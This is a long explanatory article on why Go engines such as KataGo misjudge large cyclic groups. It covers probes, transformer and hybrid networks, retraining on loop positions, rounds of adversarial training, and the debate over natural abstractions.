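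Researchers have used some of these methods on Go networks, but not to test what happens on a loop. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), which predates the attack, used linear probes on two move-prediction networks, with labels from 10,000 human-annotated games. The probes predicted Go terms in the annotations, such as "atari" and "ko", as well as simple patterns of stones. The patterns were easiest to predict from the early layers, and the terms from the later ones. This is evidence that the networks represent something related to the safety of stones. But a commentator may mention atari when it is interesting and ignore it when it is obvious, so probes trained on these labels can't show whether a network represents the number of liberties a chain has.

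*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) measures how particular combinations of stones affect a network's estimate of who is winning. Professional players could make sense of some results. In one case, the surrounding stones made another stone nearly worthless, much as a human would judge a wasted move. Other results confused them, including two combinations that shared two of their three stones but favoured opposite sides. The examples the players discussed involve three or four stones, but a large loop closes only when dozens are in place, so combinations this small are unlikely to reveal how a network judges a large loop.

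Du considered liberty counting a natural subject for this kind of work. She chose Leela Zero over KataGo partly because KataGo receives liberty counts and ladder results as input, so how it finds them is a less interesting question. Her list of open problems includes how a network recognises that a chain in atari can escape by extending to three liberties. To do this, the network must identify a chain of any shape and count its liberties. Two participants in a research programme did preliminary work on the problem. In the LessWrong discussion where Wu set out his explanation, Du wrote that a group working on a question related to liberty counting hadn't got very far. She still thought it was "likely not that hard to get a rough idea" of why the attack works.

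The tools have improved since then. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks the calculations of a strong chess network, Leela Chess Zero, into features that people can interpret. It then traces how these features lead to a move and checks the result by intervening on them. The method is designed for transformers, so it would need changes to work on a convolutional network such as Latest. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have traced KataGo's evaluation of a loop in this way, patched the channels at layer 26 or probed for an inflated count.

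## Whether the type of network is to blame: convolutions, transformers and hybrids

If KataGo misjudges loops because its convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, a network that links every point directly to every other should misjudge them less often. Transformers have such links, but a pure transformer still loses to the cyclic attack. A hybrid of transformer and convolutional designs does much better than a convolutional network trained on the same games, but only against an adversary that never trained against the hybrid.

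### The same error in other engines

Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo all misjudged loops when Wu ran test positions through them. Tseng and colleagues report that the attack also works against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, which are strong engines too. A shared cause seems more likely than a separate one for each engine.

Wang and colleagues report that the adversary trained only against KataGo also beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF in 3.5%. These rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, but a program that loses to human amateurs should have won almost none of these games. An experienced Go player, commenting on the LessWrong post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, gives a plausible explanation for the gap. The commenter suggests that the adversary has memorised particular sequences that lead KataGo into a loop, and that other engines prefer different moves along the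 way but misjudge the loop just as badly once it is on the board. If so, the win rate of an adversary that wasn't trained against an engine mostly measures how often that engine happens to play the moves that lead to a loop, and is a poor guide to how well it judges loops.

The list of affected engines isn't enough to identify the cause of the weakness, because the engines have too much in common. The open-source ones follow AlphaZero's design, with convolutions, tree search and self-play games in which large loops are rare, and Tseng and colleagues think the closed ones, Golaxy and FineArt, probably do too. KataGo differs from AlphaZero's original network in having global pooling, which summarises the whole board within a single layer, as Wu explained on the podcast All Things Go, in a conversation that Go Magic adapted into an article. KataGo still misjudges loops, so a whole-board summary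 isn't enough to prevent the weakness. A transformer's layers, however, can pass information between particular stones, which such a summary can't do.

### What attention can and can't do for a count

A transformer replaces the convolution with attention. At each layer, every point i computes a query q, a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers derived from its current activations with learned weights. The point then receives

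$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query and the sums run over all points of the board. The weight a is large when the query of point i matches the key of point j, however far apart the two are. Information that needs nine convolutions to cross half the board can arrive in one step.

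Attention removes the distance problem but doesn't provide a method of counting. To add up the liberties of its own chain, a stone must attend to the other stones of that chain and ignore the rest. Two distant stones of the same colour belong to the same chain only if other stones link them, so earlier layers must have identified which stones share a chain. The attention weights also add up to one, so the result is an average. If each stone attends equally to all the stones of its chain, a 16-stone loop with four liberties and an 8-stone chain with two both give 0.25 liberties per stone. To recover the total, the network also needs the size of the chain or some fixed reference.

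A transformer could solve both problems. In principle, the stones in a chain could come to share a label through attention over distances that double at every layer, so five layers would be enough for a loop of 40 stones. But a transformer can also attend only to adjacent points and pass running totals from stone to stone, as a convolutional network might. In *Go has been un-solved*, Wu argues that a correct method takes up more of the network's capacity and isn't worth it for such rare shapes. That argument applies to either design. Before anyone had run the experiment, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

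### A transformer that learned from its own games

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go engine with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, in place of the convolutional layers. Their network had 16 layers, and they otherwise followed a training recipe similar to KataGo's. It trained only on games against itself, whereas earlier Go transformers had learned from the games of humans or convolutional engines and might have picked up their errors.

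Training took 563 days of computing on a V100 processor, at most about 3.5% of what Wang and colleagues estimate for Latest. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same computation per move, so it needed a lot of search to play well. The team used matches against KataGo to estimate the transformer's rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits, about level with the strongest professionals.

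They also arranged three games against professionals, with the engine using 65,536 visits per move. According to FAR AI's results page *Vision transformer*, the engine beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after falling behind in the Flying Dagger opening, and won the rematch by 4 points when Li agreed to avoid that opening. Three games are too few to establish its exact strength. KataGo had the same weakness in the Flying Dagger until Wu added positions from the opening to its training. The transformer's training didn't include them, and the weakness seems to have come back.

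The transformer also had the weakness with loops. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer did far worse in the second test despite having 128 times as much search, so the first result was poor evidence of its safety. Humans can exploit the weakness too. Pelrine built a loop against the transformer at 65,536 visits and won by resignation.

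The fine-tuned adversary tends to fill most of the board and to build small groups inside the loop. In one sample game, it claimed the centre at move 17, and the transformer completed a loop around the adversary's central group at move 248. Seven moves later, the transformer captured that inner group, which should have made the loop safe. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a second inner group, and by move 283 the transformer could no longer save the loop. The adversary captured it at move 335. Wu doubts that such differences between attacks mean much, since they may only reflect what one adversary happened to find.

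Tseng and colleagues also found that the transformer misjudges loops on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original adversary never beat KataGo on a board smaller than 12 by 12, but that may have had more to do with the difficulty of building a trap in so little room than with KataGo's judgment. Examining positions directly avoids that problem. Opposite edges of an 11 by 11 board are only ten steps apart, so the transformer's error doesn't depend on long distances.

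### Convolution is not necessary for the error

Tseng and colleagues conclude from this experiment that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Beyond the Board*, who had speculated that convolutions might be inherently vulnerable, accepted that this now looked wrong. A network without convolution has the same weakness, so convolution isn't a necessary cause, but it could still make the weakness worse. Testing that would require training a convolutional network with the same recipe and the same amount of computing, then attacking both equally hard. The 78% can't be compared directly with the KataGo results, because the adversaries, search settings and amounts of training all differ.

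The transformer was also small and briefly trained compared with top engines. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or another design might solve the problem. A deeper network would have more room for a correct method of counting, but Latest already has 40 blocks and still misjudges loops, so it isn't clear that depth alone would solve it.

Double counting could still explain the weakness in a modified form. The transformer's attention may have learned to pass running totals between neighbours, in which case it would share KataGo's faulty method as well as its symptoms. The earlier formula for the running total on a loop gives a rough way to check. If totals moved one point per layer for 16 layers, the network would overcount the liberties of loops with fewer than about 33 stones and undercount those of longer loops, so large loops would look too weak. If the transformer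 overrates large loops as well, either its totals move more than one point per layer or the error has another source. Testing closed and cut versions of loops of various lengths could distinguish these cases.

With convolution ruled out as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only meets an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning has little reason to explore unusual strategies. Both players may come to judge the safety of groups in the same way, so neither exploits the other's errors on loops. This explanation fits every engine they tested or listed, as far as the engines' training is known. However, a convolutional network in the hybrid study learned from human games and still misjudged loops, which is hard to explain by self-play.

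### A hybrid of convolutions and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) describes a network, ResTNet, that combines the two designs. It is a stack of blocks, each either a residual block with two convolutions (R) or a transformer block (T). Where one type follows the other, the network rearranges the board into a list with one entry per point, or the list back into a board, so every point keeps its exact position.

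To find a good order for the convolutional (R) and transformer (T) blocks, Ju and colleagues trained eleven different six-block networks on the 9 by 9 board, each on a million self-play games. They played each one against small KataGo networks with two seconds per move. The all-convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and the all-transformer network 39.9%. The best order, RRTRRT, won 60.8%. Starting with a transformer block worked badly, as TRRRRT has the same mix of blocks but won only 43.9%. They take this to mean that a network should extract local patterns before it relates distant ones. The best of eleven results will usually be somewhat lucky, but RRTRRT also did well in their next test, on the full-size board.

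For that test, they compared a network of ten residual blocks with a ten-block hybrid, RRRTRRTRRT. To save computing time, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of using self-play. They then looked at how the two networks handled 24 games in which the original cyclic adversary had set up a loop against KataGo:

| Test on the 19×19 board | Ten residual blocks | Hybrid |
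|---|---|---|
| Win rate against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who owns the loop | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Losses to the cyclic adversary, starting from a loop | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting whether a ladder works | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Ownership in the second row runs from −1 to 1, so a confident prediction of the wrong owner gives an error of 4, while a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, gives an error of 1. The figures presumably cover only the stones in question, since an average of 2.58 over a full board would mean getting most of the board wrong. The convolutional network did far worse than it would have by favouring neither side, because it was usually confident that the loop was safe. KataGo makes the same mistake, but this network had never played against itself, so self-play can't be necessary for the error either. Large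 loops are rare in both human games and self-play games, which makes the training data a better candidate for the common cause.

The hybrid's error of 1.07 is no better than predicting 0 every time. But confident mistakes in about 27% of the games and perfect predictions in the rest would give the same average, and the losses in the next row suggest something close to that. If so, the hybrid judged most of the loops correctly and failed on the others as badly as KataGo does.

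Those losses come from 720 games for each network, 30 from each of the 24 positions. Ju and colleagues treat the games as independent and give margins of about three percentage points. But games from the same position tend to end the same way, so the real uncertainty is larger. In the worst case, each position would count as only one result, and the margins would be about 18 points for the convolutional network and 17 for the hybrid. Even then the two ranges wouldn't overlap, so the improvement on these positions is very likely real.

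This is the best evidence that the type of network matters, because both networks trained on the same games for the same number of steps. It is less clear what it shows about loops in particular, because the hybrid also improved a great deal on ladders, which don't involve closed loops, and was the stronger player overall. It may just be better at following any long chain of stones. Ju and colleagues didn't compare closed loops with cut ones, which would have shown whether closing the loop still misleads the hybrid.

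A bigger gap is that the adversary had trained only against KataGo. Ju and colleagues do not report fine-tuning it against the hybrid, a step that greatly raised its win rate against the pure transformer. The adversary's 23.9% win rate against the hybrid isn't comparable with the 2.5% against the transformer, because the hybrid's games began with the loop already in place. The 23.9% is better treated as a starting point for an attacker, since an adversary that wins almost a quarter of its games from prepared positions already has plenty of winning examples to learn from. It would still have to learn to reach such positions from an empty board.

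Ju and colleagues also plotted the hybrid's attention. For one point on the board, one part of a transformer block attends only to White stones that survive to the end of the game, though these are scattered across the board. This suggests that the network can gather information about life and death from far away. But each of the three transformer blocks has four such parts, and each part produces a map for every one of the 361 points, which makes 4,332 maps for a single position. A few striking examples can't show that the network uses its attention to decide whether a loop is safe.

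### KataGo's transformers of 2026

The best argument in 2024 against using transformers in Go, that they played worse for the same amount of computing, no longer holds. KataGo's first official version with support for transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. The first transformers joined the public training run on 25 August, and self-play then began to switch to them. The run's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer, although the developers reported on 15 September that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back.

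No published test of these networks on cyclic positions has turned up as of October 2026, and KataGo's announcements don't mention the subject. Even a good result would be hard to attribute to attention, because KataGo's training has included positions with large loops since December 2022. A fair test would require training a convolutional network and a transformer on identical data, checking both on closed and cut loops, and then giving a new adversary the same computing budget against each. KataGo's public ratings can't replace such a test because they come from games between KataGo networks, in which neither player is trying to make the other build a loop.

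## Whether more examples repair the concept: training on cyclic positions

One suspected cause of the weakness is that loops are rare in the training games, so in December 2022 KataGo's developers began running a small share of self-play games from positions with a large loop already on the board. This retraining also tests what the network learns. If it misjudged loops only because training rarely required it to judge them correctly, enough examples should teach it a method that works on loops of any shape. If it learns the new positions case by case, it should improve on those but stay weak on loops that look different. So far, retrained networks have reliably beaten the old adversaries, but new adversaries have then beaten the retrained networks, nearly always by capturing another loop.

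### Starting games from loops

According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of KataGo's self-play training games start from positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches, such as those from the Flying Dagger opening. The first loop positions were hand-written examples of the original adversary's strategy, and they accounted for 0.08% of games. The developers later added loops that online players had found, as *Beyond the Board* mentions, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

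A seeded position only fixes where a game begins, with no label for whether the loop is alive. KataGo plays both sides from there, and the network learns from what happens. But both sides have the same blind spot. If White fails to recognize that the loop is vulnerable, White won't attack it, the loop will survive, and the game will seem to confirm that it was safe.

Learning therefore has to start near the capture. When White needs only one or two more moves to capture the loop, even a short search finds them. White captures the loop, and the network learns to rate such positions as lost for Black. A search that begins a few moves earlier can then reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, so White attacks from there too, and the next network learns to evaluate those earlier positions.

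Wu described this pattern during the first months of retraining. In the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he wrote that the latest 60-block network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions within a few moves of the final capture. He expected the learning to need several more networks to "propagate backward" to earlier positions. Until then, he thought, an opponent could probably still exploit KataGo by making the capture inevitable long before carrying it out. This backward learning has no natural end point, because the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

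The original adversary, which had won every game against Latest without search, soon stopped working. Against KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) when KataGo played without search, and none of 50 when KataGo had 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the retrained networks for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days. After that, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing loops, but in a slightly different way.

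The network of May 2023 had trained on loops for only five months, so this could simply have been too early to judge.

### The networks of December 2023 and May 2024

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks. They called their first new program the continuous adversary because they kept replacing its victim with KataGo's newest network as training went on, from August to December 2023. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. The stones inside its loops formed nearly the same shape every time, whereas the original adversary's loops varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining left fewer loops that worked, so the adversary had to be more exact.

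In February 2024, Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, faster than the original adversary's had dropped a year earlier. The network may have learned new loops more easily by then, or an attack that always uses the same shape may be easy to learn.

For the next attack, the team went back to the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network and trained it against the network of May 2024. The result, the big adversary, builds larger, oblong loops. It did better against its victim than the continuous adversary had:

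| KataGo network | Training of the adversary (V100 days) | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest (2022, before seeding) | 2,223, from random weights | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 1,155 more | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 more | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 more | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The adversaries in the last two rows both started from the one in the second row, so they also inherited its 3,378 days of training.

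After the test on the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues noted that each gain in win rate took more computing than it had against Latest. They thought that with much more seeding, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much computing to be practical. The later results don't continue that trend. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training since seeding began as the May 2023 network, yet the big adversary needed only about a quarter as much additional computing to do better against it. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the team stopped.

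The comparison is rough, because luck seems to matter a lot. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary took so much compute to train because its sequence of victims was very long and because it happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. They don't think the December network was harder to beat than the May one. The big adversary won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous adversary's 27%, although it had never trained against that network. So the December network was already weak against loops like these, and the positions that Wu added in February had not fixed the problem by May.

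A shortage of examples in absolute terms no longer explains the weakness well. Training figures from Tseng and colleagues imply that KataGo generated about 1.26 billion training positions between the start of seeding and May 2024. Even if only 0.08% came from seeded games, that is about a million positions, and a few tenths of a percent would be several million. These estimates are rough because seeded games start in the middle and so are shorter than full ones. Many of the positions must have been near copies of each other, so there were far fewer distinct loops than examples.

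Humans could still use the attack too. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the continuous adversary's method, because the inner shape is hard to construct. With the big adversary's method, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Making a loop larger is a simple goal for a person, but it was difficult to make the inner group big without letting KataGo invade it or connect the loop to other stones.

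Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to loops. In the "gift" attack, which *Adversarial policies in Go* illustrates with sample games, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. Wu found that the network's raw predictions don't change with the superko rule in these positions, even though its input includes the rule. He thinks the network overgeneralises from similar shapes in which the rule makes no difference.

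The gift is a blunder only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged loop. After Wu added examples of the gift to the training, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. But that result, like the original adversary's failure, shows only that KataGo had learned to handle one fixed attack. Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new adversary to look for other versions of the gift.

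### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers want the strongest possible Go program, so they devote only a small part of its training to loops. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some ordinary strength for robustness. They started with Latest as the victim and the original cyclic adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the victim against the current adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it again.

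During the defence stage, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary provided about half as many examples as a self-play game. Games against the adversary therefore supplied about 10% of the examples. The team chose this mixture after trying others. When self-play made up 80% of the data or less, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go. When self-play made up 95% or more, the victim learned to beat the adversary more slowly.

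Each victim was soon winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games stayed in its training data. The nine defence stages took 282 V100 days in total, while the nine attack stages took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

But the victims rarely reached a perfect record, even against opponents that played terribly and always used the same trick. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 days of computing, and the team continued to 61 days in the hope of reaching 100%. All the victims also still lost often when they had very few visits. Throughout the last round, the victim won about 97% of its training games with 300 visits, while its win rate with 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. The network evidently still misjudged many of these positions by itself,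 and search made up for its errors.

The team then trained the adversary one last time. This final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing as the victim's. It also beat every earlier victim, including three that the adversaries from their own rounds had rarely beaten at 16 visits or more. Those three victims were probably no more robust than the last one, and their adversaries had failed to find an attack that worked.

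The final victim had also become somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits it was still clearly superhuman, but Latest won 66% of their games.

Because the final adversary had been trained alongside its victims, the team also attacked the final victim with two programs that had not been trained against the victims of the earlier rounds. The first, the atari adversary, started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on capturing loops, but it ended up capturing them too. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

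The atari adversary leaves many of its stones in atari and gets the victim to connect parts of its loop with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one side of the gap, the owner can connect on the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to split one of these joints. The victim connects it, which fills the loop's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. The victim could have saved itself by capturing any of several stones in atari.

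The second new adversary, the stalling adversary, passes for its first few moves. Its training started from the finished original adversary and took only 211 more V100 days to reach a 91% win rate at 512 visits, though it won just 5% of games at 4,096. Its loops lie in much the same places on the board as the original adversary's. This counts against the defence, because the final victim's training had begun with the original adversary's games.

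Both new adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim's 512. The extra search doesn't fully explain their wins, because each still won at least 13% of its games without any search.

### Differences that people find unimportant

All nine adversaries in the alternating rounds captured loops. Their attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the loop and in what was inside it:

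| Round | What the adversary typically built |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small living group inside a loop that has an eye |
| 2 | A very large group inside a larger loop |
| 3 | A smaller, less regular loop, closer to the centre |
| 4–6 | A small inner group at the edge of the adversary's own territory, which the victim cuts off when it moves in |
| 7–8 | An inner group with one to three kos |
| 9 | A small diamond of stones inside a square loop |

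A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the stones inside the loop first. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the attacked engines learned doesn't carry over smoothly from one version of the attack to the next.

Wu points out that loop fights vary in many ways. The loop may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The fight may be a race between the loop and an outside group, or only about whether the loop can make eyes. Each group can have a different number of liberties, some of which may depend on a ko or need a preparatory move, and the loop may contain another loop. These possibilities combine into far more situations than anyone could write down as starting positions.

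Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. KataGo plays them well because self-play produces them constantly. Wu attributes the repeated failures to too little of what KataGo learns from these races transferring to races that involve a loop.

Most of what a network learns from one version should transfer to the next. If a network counted every liberty of a loop exactly once, a loop with five liberties would be much like any other group with five liberties, and what the network had already learned about races would apply. It would need to learn the count only once, not for each loop size and interior. The need to retrain for each new version suggests that the retrained networks haven't learned such a count, or don't rely on it.

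### A patchwork or a partly repaired rule

Retraining may have taught the network to handle particular loops, while it still uses its old method for the rest. Or retraining may have partly replaced the old method with one that is more accurate on loops in general, but not yet accurate enough.

The attacks are consistent with the networks having learned a patchwork of specific cases. KataGo learned to beat the continuous adversary within months and then lost to larger loops. The final victim had trained on nine families of loops but still lost, at 512 visits, to one that resembled the first. The final adversary also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although neither had trained against the other. KataGo's network had trained on hand-picked loops and the final victim on loops produced by adversaries, yet they shared some weaknesses.

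But the improvement extends beyond the loops that the networks trained on. Tseng and colleagues tested every victim from the alternating rounds against the continuous adversary, which none of them had trained against. The victims did better with each of the first four rounds, then stopped improving. If the networks had learned a pure patchwork, we wouldn't expect the early gains unless the continuous adversary's loops happened to resemble those in the training games. Still, win rates are an indirect measure, since a victim can also win by never forming the loop.

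The usual argument that the rule was partly repaired is that attacks now take more compute, and this is true against victims that search deeply. The original adversary's attack on Latest quickly carried over to high visit counts. Neither new adversary's attack did so against the final victim, and the atari adversary's progress stalled after a total of 1,401 V100 days. At low visit counts, however, attacks didn't take more compute. The atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 V100 days, which is less compute than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit Latest.

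An adversary could also need more training to beat deep search even if the network hasn't learned a better general rule. Retraining first improves the network's evaluation of positions near the capture, so search doesn't have to look as far ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates as lost. Correcting the evaluations for the last few moves of many traps would make deep search much more effective, even if the network still had no correct method for judging a loop earlier in the trap. An adversary would then need longer traps, which take more training to find.

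The patchwork is the better of the two descriptions, though each patch extends somewhat to similar loops. A more direct test would use matched pairs of closed and cut loops, taken from neither attacks nor training positions, and vary their size and contents step by step. The patchwork would be confirmed if a retrained network's errors were concentrated on loops unlike its training positions. If the errors had shrunk by about the same amount everywhere, the rule itself would have improved. The activation recordings from retrained networks can't settle this because they cover only one looped board.

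Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, since learning to beat any one attack takes little compute. The obstacle is the compute needed to find new attacks. They suggest looking for faster attack methods, or replacing self-play with training against a population of different opponents, which might turn up loops without anyone pointing them out. Wu describes so many kinds of loop fight that covering them one at a time looks hopeless unless training on each new example also improves the network's play in the others.

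### Networks since May 2024

As of October 2026, the May 2024 network is the latest official one known to have a published attack against it. It wasn't KataGo's best for long, because the developers began releasing larger networks with 28 blocks that same month. Tseng and colleagues left these out because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run them without further work. KataGo has trained for more than two years since then.

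KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for a May release, lists new hardware support, bug fixes and preparations for transformers, but no change aimed at loops. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports that the transformer networks released in mid-2026 misread complicated fights less often. It gives no figures, doesn't mention loops, and has a commercial interest in the upgrade.

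Today's networks probably beat all the adversaries of 2022 to 2024, as each retrained network has beaten the attacks in its training data. It is unclear whether a new adversary could beat them. The last three official networks that researchers attacked each lost a large share of games to a new adversary, but the extra training may have made today's networks harder to beat.

A KataGo release in October 2025 added an experimental cache, off by default, that could help people who study such positions. If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position too. With a cyclic group, this would carry the correction backwards from the capture within a single analysis session, much as seeded training does over months. It wouldn't change the network, so KataGo could make the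 same mistake in the next game.

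## What the failure says about concepts learned from patterns

KataGo plays ordinary capturing races extremely well, but it misjudged new loops even after training on many others. So it's unclear whether its network has the concept of a liberty, or of a living group, or only something that gives the same answers in most games.

### What counts as having the concept

The easiest standard is to be right in the cases that usually come up, and KataGo clearly meets it. If vulnerable loops appear in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, a network could misjudge every one of them and still be right almost all the time. Wu made the same distinction about playing strength when he told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

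A stricter standard for having a concept is to apply it correctly in every case. This is reasonable for liberties, which KataGo's hand-written code counts correctly on any board. It is too strict for living groups, because even professionals get hard cases wrong and nobody would conclude that they lack the concept.

KataGo's mistakes about cyclic groups have a different cause from a professional's mistakes in a long fight. The professional has usually missed a move because there were many to consider. In the matched positions, closing or cutting the loop changes KataGo's evaluation a great deal, even though the liberties, the best moves and the fate of every group stay the same. Someone with the concept of a living group may misjudge difficult groups, but their judgment shouldn't depend on a feature that makes no difference to whether the group lives.

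Under the most demanding standard, the network must follow the definition when it works out the answer. More than one procedure would meet this standard, because flood fill and passing sets of points from stone to stone both count every liberty exactly once. A network that used either would count liberties correctly on loops it had never seen, for the same reason that it counted them correctly on straight chains.

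Human players can meet this standard for liberties. The rule takes one sentence to state, and a beginner can follow a chain and count the empty points beside it even if nobody has built that shape before. Strong players judge most groups at a glance and sometimes get them wrong, but they can go back and count. KataGo can't check its judgment this way, because its search relies on the same network that made the judgment.

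The comparison is a little unfair, though, because people usually learn the liberty rule from a teacher or a book, while KataGo's network has to infer whatever it needs from the results of games. Human skill shows that the concept is easy to state and use, but not that a learner would discover it just by seeing who wins.

### Two rules that agree almost everywhere

In the LessWrong discussion of the attack, Wu described two rules that a network might learn from ordinary games. The textbook rule counts each empty point next to a group once. The recursive rule adds up liberties from stone to stone, like the running total in the double-counting explanation, but subtracts a penalty when an empty point touches the group on more than one side.

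The penalty corrects the small error that the bare running total makes on bent chains. It does nothing for the large ring from the double-counting example, where each liberty touches only one stone:

| Shape | Textbook rule | Recursive rule with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Three stones in a row, in the open | 8 | 8 |
| Three stones bent at a right angle, in the open | 7 | 7 |
| The large ring, cut at one corner | 4 | 4 |
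| The large ring, closed | 4 | 9 after 16 rounds, 21 after 40 |

Wu considers the textbook rule mathematically more elegant but the recursive rule simpler to carry out, since it keeps no record of the points it has visited. He compares leaving out the record to a common programming mistake, in which code that explores a network of connected points doesn't check for places it has already been. The code is often shorter without the check, but it then works on branching networks and fails on networks with loops.

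The two rules give nearly the same results in normal play, so Wu thinks a small difference in how easy they are to learn could determine which one the engine learns.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example of how little high agreement can mean. In their version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column still has room. Suppose a program ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random. Its move is certain to be legal whenever no column is full. If each column holds n discs, and a position consists of the seven column heights, the share of positions with no full column is

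$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7$$

This is 34% for the usual six rows and 99.3% for a thousand rows. On the taller board, the program would look nearly perfect when tested on random positions, even though it has no information about the board. An opponent who could choose the test positions would expose the program immediately by filling a column.

The adversary similarly makes loops common in its games against KataGo, so a disagreement that hardly mattered in training now decides who wins. KataGo's judgment is far better than a random guess, and nobody has shown that its network uses Wu's recursive rule. But the example shows why we can't infer from millions of good games which rule a network has learned.

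### The debate over natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world are useful to almost anyone. Its best-known proponent is John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. If it holds for Go, a network trained on enough games should learn roughly the same concepts of liberties and living groups that people use.

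The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, previously titled *Go has been un-solved*, counts KataGo's failure as "a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis". Its author had learned Go largely by getting better at recognising liberties and living and dead groups. Because Go is so simple and has so few concepts, the author had been "utterly certain" that programs like AlphaGo would learn these concepts robustly.

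The author thought the damage to the hypothesis depended on what happened next. If KataGo had only one or two bugs, some adversarial training might remove them. If it had a huge number, a new adversary might always find another. The evidence since then falls between these cases. Retraining hasn't removed the weakness, but almost every successful new attack has used a loop. That looks more like one persistent fault than many separate ones, although the gift attack shows that loops aren't the only problem.

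A commenter on the post made the argument against the hypothesis more precise by describing natural concepts as attractors, meaning that learners settle on only a few of the endless possible concepts. A learner that gets close to the concept of a tree should therefore end up learning the real one. But KataGo seems to have settled on something that is almost the concept of a liberty. It matches the real concept nearly everywhere in normal play, yet weak players can exploit the difference. The commenter called this "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis and doubted that a concept should be called natural if a corrupted version is just as easy to find.

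This is a good argument against the idea that great skill guarantees human concepts. KataGo evidently doesn't track Wu's "fighting liberties" correctly, any more than the textbook count, since closing the loop in the matched positions doesn't change how the fight should go. If it did track them, the hypothesis would survive, because KataGo may need fighting liberties rather than the textbook count and would have learned the more useful concept.

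Wu replied to the commenter that Go offers two simple concepts, not one. This weakens both the case against the hypothesis and the hypothesis itself, because it means we can't predict what a learner will find just from which concept looks simplest to a mathematician. We also have to know which concept is easy for that learner to compute, and this may differ between a person and a network.

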